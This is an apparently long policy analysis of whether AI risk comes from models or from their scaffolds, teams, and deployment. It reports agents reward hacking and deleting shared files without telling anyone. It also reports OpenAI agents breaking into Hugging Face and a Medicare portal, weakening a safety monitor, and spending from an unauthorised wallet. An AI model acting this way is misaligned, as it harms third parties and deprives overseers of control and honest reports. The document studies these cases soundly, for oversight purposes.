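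The intervention doubled the model's accuracy, which is impressive, but the social interpretation is only one possible explanation. The intervention also made the model check its work far more often, which might improve accuracy without any debate. Kim, Lai and colleagues estimate that most of the effect did not come through such habits. But when they strengthened other conversational features, chosen at random, accuracy rose only about 4 percentage points more than when they strengthened features unrelated to conversation. Most of the improvement therefore came from something specific to the one feature. Suppressing that feature lowered accuracy by only about 3 points, which is odd if internal debate contributed much to the model's performance.

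The training experiments support the social interpretation better. Small models rewarded only for accuracy and correct formatting began to question themselves and shift perspective. Models trained first on dialogues also improved faster than models trained first on monologues, especially early on. These models had only about 3 billion parameters, so the effect may be different in frontier models.

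The whole debate happens inside one model, so an evaluator who tests the model tests every participant at once. Strengthening or suppressing the debate, as these researchers did, requires access to the model's internals, which only the developer can grant for a closed model.

### One agent against a team

Separate agents that exchange messages are a better test of the system premise. The usual mistake in such tests is to compare a team with a single agent that has done much less work. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) gives a simple rule for avoiding it, which is to compare the team with the best single agent that the same total budget can buy. The budget has to include communication. A message of m tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) costs about 2m, because one agent writes it and another reads it. If each agent in a chain uses x tokens for its own work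 and the chain has L handovers, the total cost is approximately

(L + 1)x + 2mL.

With four handovers, 1,000 tokens of work per agent and 250 tokens per message, the total is 7,000 tokens. The fair comparison is therefore with a single agent that can use 7,000 tokens, not 1,000.

The broadest comparison of this kind comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, they tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, using the same tools and instructions. Each model worked either alone or in one of four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents never communicate and a program merges their answers. In a centralised team, a coordinator hands out work and checks it. In a decentralised team, the members debate with one another. A hybrid team has a coordinator and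 some direct contact between members.

| Task | Success rate of a single agent | Change with the best kind of team | Change with the worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Work at a command line | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

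The changes are relative, so the best teams' rise in financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1% success counts as a gain of about 81%. The average change across all tasks and kinds of team was −0.3%, but results varied widely.

The agents' records explain the extremes. To analyse a merger, one agent could read the company's filings while another searched the news and a third assessed the effect on operations. A single agent had to do these jobs one after another and ran out of steps. In Minecraft, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the ingredients and crafted the object in three turns. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and it used up its budget on messages. If general intelligence first appears as a patchwork of agents, it is therefore more likely to appear in work that is easy to divide.

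Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because there was less room to improve and the messages between agents still used compute. The office tasks were a partial exception.

The researchers report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures, and are easy to misread as increases in the number of mistakes. Measured by failed tasks, the error rate was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. A safety regulator would still care about the difference between the kinds of team.

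The study has limits. The researchers matched the maximum number of steps for teams and single agents, but they reported that teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens to perform as well as a single agent. On two sets of tasks, they tested each arrangement on only 20 problems. The best models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and today's models can work alone for much longer. That could make teams less useful on these tasks, or useful on larger ones that nobody could test then.

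Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain mathematically why a team can lose. Let Y be the right answer to a question, C everything that a single agent can see, and M the messages that the members of a team pass on. If the team produces M from C alone, a theorem called the data processing inequality applies:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

Here I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't reveal more about the answer than the material it summarises, so an agent that reads only the summary can't do better than an ideal agent with the original. But real agents overlook facts in the middle of long documents and are misled by irrelevant ones, so a team that filters the material first may match or beat a single agent that reads everything.

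The two researchers gave single agents and five kinds of team the same number of thinking tokens and asked them questions that require linking several facts. A single agent came first, or tied for first within the margin of error, at nearly every budget. Teams looked better with a budget of 100 tokens, which is too few for either a single agent or a team to reason usefully. Teams also did well with Gemini 2.5 Pro. With a budget of 500 tokens, two kinds of team scored 66% on one set of questions and a single agent scored 60%. The researchers attribute some of this to uneven use of the budget. A single Gemini agent tended to stop well short of its budget, while a team called the model several times and so did more thinking.

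This theorem doesn't count against Hayek or Hutchins, because it assumes that one agent could see everything, which no manufacturer or sailor in their examples can. Agents that search for different things also bring back information that was never in C, so the financial teams could win without contradicting the theorem. The collective premise is strongest where nobody can gather the knowledge in one place. If the developer could give one model all the documents, having a society of agents read them often just costs more money.

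A builder also has to decide which models to put in a team. *AgentBalance* (2025) compares methods for designing teams under equal token budgets, and proposes choosing the models before the connections between them. With the smallest budget, this method scored 71.9 on a broad multiple-choice exam, about 10 points more than two methods that concentrate on the connections. With the largest budget, its lead was about 1 point. The choice of models apparently mattered most when the token budget was small.

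### Coordination without better agents

Coordination might also make a population more capable even if no individual agent improves, as in the mathematical model in *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine*. Its agents meet in pairs, and each chooses to go or to defer, like drivers at a narrow bridge. If both go, each loses 1 point. If both defer, each gets 3. If only one goes, it gets 6 and the other gets 2. Without roles, the agents settle into choosing at random and average 2.5 points each. If the agents in each pair can tell which of them usually goes first, they average 4 points each, 60% more.

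Roles emerge once a product of four quantities is greater than 1:

persistence of identity × cognitive capacity × clarity of signals × strength of shared conventions > 1.

Suppose the product is 0.8, and the platform's operator makes the signals between agents 30% clearer. The product rises to 1.04, which is past the threshold, and the agents begin to sort themselves into roles. Tests of single agents would miss this, but someone with data on the whole platform could see the change coming, because the agents' identities begin to vary together measurably before the threshold is reached.

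This is a mathematical result about a simple game, and nobody has shown that real networks behave this way. Its author suggests testing this in populations of AI agents. Since cognitive capacity is one of the four quantities, a more capable model would bring every platform that uses it closer to the threshold.

### The same task with a different model

The opposite experiment keeps the task fixed and changes the model. The largest contrast comes from the UK AI Security Institute's December test of OpenAI models on its hardest simulated network, which had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). A model with a 78% success rate would complete all 12 runs only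 about one time in twenty, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is probably higher than 78%.

All three models came from one developer, faced the same network and had their cyber safeguards switched off. The comparison isolates the effect of the model only if they also had the same scaffold, token budget and starting access. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. If Sol had the same advantage, the error can't explain the difference between them, but it still made the network easier to hack than the institute intended. A real company's security team might also have noticed the intrusion, since the fastest run took more than five hours.

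A test that counts only complete success also exaggerates differences between models. If an intrusion takes 20 steps and one failure ends the attempt, a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time will complete 12% of its attempts, while one that succeeds 99% of the time will complete 82%. The security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI, used a more gradual scale. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 security challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). The success rate more than doubled, which is a large improvement for one change of model but smaller than a jump from never succeeding to always succeeding.

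*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives every model the same coding agent as part of its scaffold. On eight open-ended problems in AI research, the model decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, and the agent does the programming. This separates research judgement from skill at writing code. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task, and the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Because the coding agent is fixed, better models are the natural explanation for that trend. But even a model with excellent judgement could not have run the experiments without the coding agent, so each score reflects both, and only the differences between models' scores can be attributed to the models.

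The choice of model also affects how an agent behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it. The security start-up Gray Swan measures reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading or breaking a rule instead of doing the job. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant run five times. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%.

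Models from the same company can differ greatly too. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists two newer Google models at 8.0% and 18.6%. Its scenarios are private, so developers can't train their models on them. Every model is tested on the same scenarios, but the scaffold can still affect the comparison. A shared scaffold may suit some models better than others, and if each model runs in its own company's scaffold, the rate reflects both the model and the scaffold. Neither problem is likely to account for a gap of 62 percentage points, though either could easily change the order of models a point or two apart.

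These rates are hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that safety is not a model property, though they made that claim mainly about misuse. In these experiments, the user asks for ordinary work and the agent breaks the rules. A hospital that picked the less expensive of two models could make its assistant many times more likely to cheat, even with everything else unchanged.

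### When the model and the team both change

The most informative experiments vary the model and its surroundings together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments at Harvard Business School with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test. Correct code failed this test, so an agent could pass it only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit the correct code anyway or report the fault.

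Agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared file that showed each teammate's code and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, 33% cheated even though the file was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, rather than to working in a group. The sentence said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Only 4 of 68 team members cheated without it, while 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when their instructions included it.

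Other agents' behavior also had a large effect on cheating. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented this. An AI reviewer rejected all but 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents who saw them in the file still cheated, perhaps because the rejected code showed them how. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheat, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Warnings from honest agents held it to 12%.

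Claude Opus 5.5 behaved quite differently. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

For *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the project 200 times. No run copied the cheat, and none removed it. This is consistent with Vaid's experiments, in which Claude didn't copy cheats either. Vaid's 94% came from an OpenAI model.

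Claude models are not necessarily immune to copying cheats. Vaid tested only one of them and cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier one, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Vaid's experiments were also narrow, since every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. All 3,055 agents in the large networks followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem.

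### Why there is no percentage split

There is no general answer to what percentage of an AI system's capability or danger comes from the model. Results for two of Vaid's models show why. Each figure is the percentage of agents that cheated, out of 78.

| Model | No accepted cheat in the file | One accepted cheat in the file |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |

If a company moves from the top left of this table to the bottom right, cheating rises by 69 percentage points. If it changes the model first, cheating falls by 8 points, and the accepted cheat then adds 77. If the accepted cheat comes first, it adds 41 points, and the new model then adds 28. The model's share of the rise is therefore −12% or 41%, depending only on the order of the changes.

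The order would stop mattering if the accepted cheat had the same effect on both models. The difference between its two effects is the interaction:

(86 − 9) − (58 − 17) = 36 points.

With samples this small, the 8-point gap in the first column could easily be chance, but the 36-point interaction could not. Averaging the two orders attributes 14% of the rise to the model, but that share would be different for any other pair of models. For Claude Opus 5.5, the accepted cheat contributed nothing.

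Capability also depends on how a model interacts with the way its team is organised. In the comparison by Kim, Gu and colleagues, OpenAI's models working alone on financial analysis succeeded 46.5% of the time and Google's 28%. In centralised teams they reached 79% and 74%, which narrowed the gap from 18.5 percentage points to 5. On the planning tasks, Anthropic's models fell from 68% alone to 31% in a hybrid team. In the researchers' general formula for predicting performance, a model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents accounted for about 36% of the variation in new cases. Adding all their measures of coordination raised this only to 37%.

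Even if models and scaffolds didn't interact, the percentage attributed to each would be misleading, because it depends on what the researchers chose to compare. The scaffold will seem to matter most if they test five nearly identical models in very different scaffolds, but the model will if they test models released years apart in nearly identical scaffolds. Bates and Gupta's 80% for human groups has the same limitation.

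The experiments support a rough division of roles. The model sets much of what any arrangement can achieve; for example, no scaffold that the AI Security Institute gave GPT-5.6 Sol got it through the hardest network. The surrounding system determines how much of that ability people get, and can nearly double a success rate or cut it by more than two thirds. Both affect whether an agent follows the rules. A weak form of the system premise is therefore correct, since nobody can predict a system's behaviour from its model alone. The evidence contradicts the stronger form, which treats the model as one interchangeable component.

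Luna's jump from 7% to 94% is the best evidence in these experiments for exempting models from regulation on the grounds that model tests reveal too little. Vaid instead concludes from it that evaluators should let a model see other agents' graded work before they judge the model. Such a test requires the model, some programming problems and a text file of other agents' submissions, all of which a developer has before release.

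## Measurements of how widely frontier development is spread

A regulator can require developers to run tests like Vaid's only if there are few enough developers to find. The dispersal premise is that there are too many, or soon will be. People who rely on it often treat four activities as one: using advanced AI, adapting it, training it at the frontier, and owning the chips it runs on. In the hospital example, the nurses use a model, and the start-up could adapt an open-weight model by training it further on medical notes. But neither the start-up nor the hospital could train a frontier model from scratch or buy the chips to do it. So the number of people who can use or adapt AI is a poor guide to the number who could train a frontier model.

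### Using advanced AI

OpenAI's products have around one billion users, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the group estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The fall was steeper on one test of PhD-level science, where the cost of scoring 75% dropped in less than 18 months from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

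These costs are what a customer pays for answers from a finished model. They fall when chips improve or when a developer gets the same answers from a smaller model, but the cost of building the next model can rise at the same time. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on computing power in 2025 and planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

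Open weights also let people use AI without any company's continuing permission. Chinese firms such as Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai publish the weights of strong models, and Western firms have joined them. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the French company Mistral had released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters. Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, but cost a tenth as much.

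Downloading the best open model is easier than running it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* has 2.8 trillion parameters, which alone would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips at one byte each. A small company can rent that many chips by the hour, but the model is too large for a laptop. Home users have to wait for smaller models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year.

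Some of this widely available capability is dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch AI researchers reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. The dispersal premise is true of who can use AI, and anyone planning defences should assume that criminals can afford AI as capable as the best models of a year earlier.

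### Adapting it

The usual way to adapt an open-weight model is fine-tuning, or training it a little further on new examples. *Can open-weight models ever be safe*, from the European think tank CFG, describes this as cheap and not very difficult, and notes that Hugging Face already offers thousands of versions of advanced models without their safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) judges that existing governance frameworks are not equipped for the risks this creates. The premise therefore holds for adaptation too, provided that the developer has published the weights. Customers can adapt a closed model only through the developer's servers and on the developer's terms.

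A developer that releases its model's weights still makes decisions that affect everyone who uses the model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws, and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. Someone with enough skill and data might be able to train the ability back in, but that is more work than downloading a model that already has it. The account comes from Moonshot's own launch post, and Maier points out that outsiders could not check the post's figures until the weights were public. A law could require such a test and an outside check of the results, and it would need to bind only Moonshot, not everyone who downloads the model.

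If many people can adapt models, they may also invent things that the large developers didn't. *AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025) describes how developers take a technique that someone first built around a model and train it into the model itself. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published both this paper and Danzig's.

Their best-known example is chain-of-thought prompting. Users found that a model solved more problems if they told it to work step by step, and OpenAI then trained its o1 model to do this without the instruction. In a second example, researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, learned to find the patterns inside a model that represent concepts such as honesty, and to strengthen or weaken them while the model was running. They then developed "circuit breakers", a form of training that interrupts a model's internal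 activity when it starts to represent something harmful. These researchers later founded Gray Swan, the company that now measures how often agents cheat.

The examples suggest that a useful outside invention often ends up in a large developer's model, because only the company that holds the weights can train it in. They are weaker evidence that outsiders do much of the inventing. Researchers at Google wrote the best-known paper on chain-of-thought prompting, and a third example, a program that plays Go, was developed entirely inside DeepMind. Schiestle and Imbrie also chose cases in which the transfer succeeded, so their examples can't show how often inventions stay outside.

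Ideas spread in the other direction as well. DeepSeek announced a reasoning model in November 2024, about two months after OpenAI released the first version of o1. Schiestle and Imbrie conclude that such inventions widen the group of people who contribute to the frontier but are "not a panacea" for the concentration of power.

They also argue that if developers will later train models to do what scaffolds do today, testing whole systems can give evaluators early warning of what those models will be able to do. In government tests of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the whole system beat human experts on some biological research tasks, but the model alone did not.

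### How far open models trail

The distance between open and closed models limits what a regulator can achieve by overseeing a few leaders. Epoch AI measures it with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The absolute numbers mean nothing by themselves, but differences between models can be compared. Since September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. If that rate is steady, a gap in points converts into time:

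lag in years = (best closed score − best open score) ÷ 14.

In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3, which scored 157.33. When Moonshot announced it on 16 July, the best closed model was Claude Fable 5, with 162.48. The 5.15-point gap converts to 4.4 months. The release dates give the same lag, since OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, the first closed model to pass Kimi K3's score, on 5 March, 4.4 months before Kimi K3 was announced.

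The formula is less reliable for the newest closed model. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, which is 16.7 points above Kimi K3, so the formula gives a lag of 14 months. But the closed leaders had passed Kimi K3's level only eight months before Anthropic released Fable 5.2. The two figures differ because the formula is based on the closed leaders' usual rate of progress, and they gained about 15 points in those eight months, more than they usually gain in a year.

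Eight months is also a reasonable guess for how long Moonshot will need to catch up. Its best score rose by 16.75 points in the year to July 2026. Another year at that pace would bring it to 174 in July 2027, eight months after Fable 5.2.

Moonshot has probably narrowed the gap somewhat since Epoch AI's September data, because it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. The model scores 55 on a separate index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts the best closed models 11 or 12 points ahead. The two indexes use different scales, so this gap can't be converted into a lag by dividing it by 14.

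Other measurements give a range of answers:

| What the researchers compared | How far open models were behind |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro and one closed American model, on a third index (EconoTimes) | 93 days |
| General capability since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| Cybersecurity, two open models (AI Security Institute) | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
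| Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | About 7 months |

Clark (2026) reports the AI Security Institute's figure in the newsletter *Import AI 465* and adds that the lag had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The open models were somewhat further behind on simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps, than on tests of single skills. The trend is different for general capability, where Epoch AI measured a lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

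These estimates may all understate the lag, because developers can train models to do well on public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models are 4 to 6 months behind on public ones but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Epoch AI also reports some evidence that open-weight developers optimise for benchmarks more aggressively.

A lag of 4 to 10 months gives defenders some time. If the AI Security Institute finds in January that a closed model can break into hospital networks, hospitals can expect a downloadable model with similar skill by about November at the latest. Before then, they can repair their systems and the government can warn others. The length of the lag also suggests that Kapoor and Narayanan were roughly right that holding back a model gains only months.

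The lag matters much less for duties that concern a developer's own conduct. If OpenAI's agents escape from an internal test, the harm can occur that day, whether or not Moonshot will have a similar model by the summer. A lag of a few months can also cover a large difference in ability. When Epoch AI launched its index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task that a model could complete, so Kimi K3's gap of 5.15 points was about one doubling.

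### Training at the frontier

Epoch AI's data also give a rough count of frontier developers. Between September 2024 and June 2026, 13 models set a new record on the index. OpenAI made ten, Google DeepMind two and Anthropic one. At the start of September 2026, ten organisations had a model within 14 points of the best, or about a year's progress. Six were American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Thinking Machines) and four were Chinese (Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai). Ball and Ramakrishnan's estimate of five to ten American firms still looks about right.

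These companies compete closely. GPT-4 held the top score for about a year after its release in 2023, but Epoch AI finds that no later model has led for much longer than three months. A law that named today's leader would soon be out of date, though one based on general criteria would still cover this small group of companies as their ranking changed.

Competing at the frontier costs far more than one training run. Bengio and colleagues' estimate of hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system leaves out much of what a company spends to remain competitive. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research and development computing power for experiments rather than the final training of models it released. In 2025, research and training used about half of its total computing power. If spending followed the same proportions, research and training accounted for roughly $8 billion of the $16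 billion total.

Supporters of the dispersal premise can reply that developers who follow the leaders need much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations, compared with 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5 and 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4. Kimi K2.5 came out about six months after both models and scored slightly below GPT-5 with about one eleventh of the computing power, and slightly above Grok 4 with about one eighty-sixth. Epoch AI labels its figures for the two American models speculative, but even if they were several times too high, Kimi K2.5 would still have used much less. A strong open model can therefore fall well below a legal compute threshold.

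Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one, may be one reason following is cheaper than leading. A White House official has accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3, as Stan reported in *White House* (2026). Distillation helps a company catch up with the leaders, but it cannot by itself take the company past them. It also depends on access to the leaders' models, which they can restrict.

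Decentralised training, which might leave no company to regulate, is still far from the frontier. INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect and its partners trained in 2024 on machines spread over several continents, scores 100.2 on Epoch AI's index. That is about the same as LLaMA-13B, a small model that Meta released 21 months earlier. A common rule of thumb puts the number of training operations at

6 × parameters × training tokens.

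INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 10^22 operations. Volunteers trained a later model, Covenant-72B, over the internet in 2026. It has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which comes to 4.8 × 10^23 operations. By these estimates, its training used about one twelfth as much computation as Kimi K2.5's and a thousandth as much as Grok 4's.

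The dispersal premise is therefore false for training at the frontier. It is closer to true for models six months or a year behind, though about a dozen organisations still do nearly all of that work. So few developers are easy to list. The harder problem for an American regulator is that four of the ten developers are in China, and a government can impose duties only on developers it has some power over.

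### Owning the chips

Chip ownership is in one respect more concentrated than model training, because a few owners hold most of the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power, and that Google alone owns about a quarter. Epoch AI measures computing power in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, and excludes chips smuggled into China.

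OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips and rent most of what they use. At the end of 2025, the five frontier developers with the most computing power were using about this much:

| Developer | H100 equivalents (best estimate) | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
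| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

These add up to about 6.1 million chips, out of roughly 16 million in operation worldwide. More than half of the world's AI computing power was therefore used for other purposes, such as choosing what people see on social media or running open models. This is the best evidence against the view that a few laboratories control everything. But it may still be hard to build a rival with the other chips, because they belong mostly to the same few cloud and internet companies and are already in commercial use.

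The leaders' share is also growing. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Its computing power grew about 17-fold, because chips also improved. In an Epoch AI scenario, OpenAI and Anthropic begin with 20% of the world's total and grow a third faster than everyone else, which would give them about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. Epoch AI expects that within a few years the leading developers will slow the growth of their computing power, dominate the industry, or both. Once they have taken up the spare supply, they can grow only about as fast as the industry produces new chips. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4, and total investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year.

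Concentrated ownership gives governments some power over developers in other countries, and Moonshot is the clearest example. The same White House official said that the company had used banned Nvidia chips to build Kimi K3, but Nvidia's chief executive disputed this. Renting chips abroad was a legal alternative. By August, a US agency was mapping how Chinese firms did this (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). In November, Moonshot was reportedly seeking access to more chips through European cloud companies (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*).

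Bloomberg obtained documents that appear to show Moonshot renting 32 servers in China with Nvidia's banned B300 chips, according to Stan's *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (2026). Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be only 256 chips, enough to be useful for experiments, but Moonshot could not have built its best models on them alone.

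On 19 November, the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects to take a year or more between major models if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Sources close to a company may exaggerate how much a restriction harms it, but Moonshot's search for chips in Europe makes the claim plausible.

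The dispersal premise is false for chip ownership, and the Moonshot case suggests that this affects how quickly open models improve. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the model's level of ability was already 4.4 months old. Just before Moonshot's next release, that level would be about 10 months old if releases were six months apart, and more than 16 months old if they were a year apart. Another Chinese developer might release a better open model in the meantime, but the licensing rule applies to all Chinese developers.

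## Incident reports and observed agent networks

Few companies train frontier models, but most of the harm could come from how other people use them. If the use premise is right, incidents should usually begin after a customer starts using a model. Their causes should lie mostly in tools, instructions and other agents if the system premise is right. Six cases from 2026 help check both predictions. Two involve OpenClaw, a free program for running AI agents on one's own computer, and Moltbook, a social network for those agents.

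| Case | What went wrong | Who made the model | Who built the scaffold or test | Who ran the agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Agents in a security test broke into another company | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Medicare portal | A research agent broke into a government website | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Weakened monitoring | Two agents disabled parts of a safety monitor | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
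| Government cyber test | An agent used someone else's credential outside the test | OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute | UK AI Security Institute |
| OpenClaw | Attackers could take over users' agents | Various companies | OpenClaw's developers and authors of add-ons | Individual users |
| Moltbook | Spam, manipulation and a security breach | Various companies | OpenClaw's developers and Moltbook's operator | Individual users |

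### Three cases inside OpenAI

After the Hugging Face intrusion in July, OpenAI began publishing reports of its agents' misbehaviour. It released six in September under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*), and the total had reached 19 by 16 October (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). One model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and made a payment from it. Both wrote out doubts about whether their actions were ethical before going ahead.

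The Hugging Face intrusion is the best-documented case. OpenAI gives its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also investigated it (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a specific flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some tasks are impossible. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat and found one another through a shared store of software packages. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked, because they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the intrusion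 could not have raised their scores.

Part of this supports the system premise. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others. But about 95% of the participants were copies of one internal research model. OpenAI had trained that model, started the test and kept the records.

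OpenAI could have intervened at several points. It had unintentionally rewarded some cheating in training, and its test gave agents no safe way to abandon an impossible task. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI also had software that monitored the written reasoning of many of its other agents, but did not run it on this test. The company later estimated that the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

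In an evaluation after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual scaffold and instructions. Most of the controlled experiments found smaller effects, though OpenAI was testing its own models.

Outsiders could have closed some of the routes. The maker of the package store had shipped software with undiscovered flaws, Hugging Face's systems also had flaws, and some Hugging Face users had left credentials exposed on the internet. But none of them knew that the agents existed. Hugging Face reported an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents four days later.

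The Australian case is simpler. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, could have prevented the break-in by fixing the flaw that the agent used, which a human attacker might also have used. OpenAI could have kept the agent off the live internet, as it later did for models in training or evaluation.

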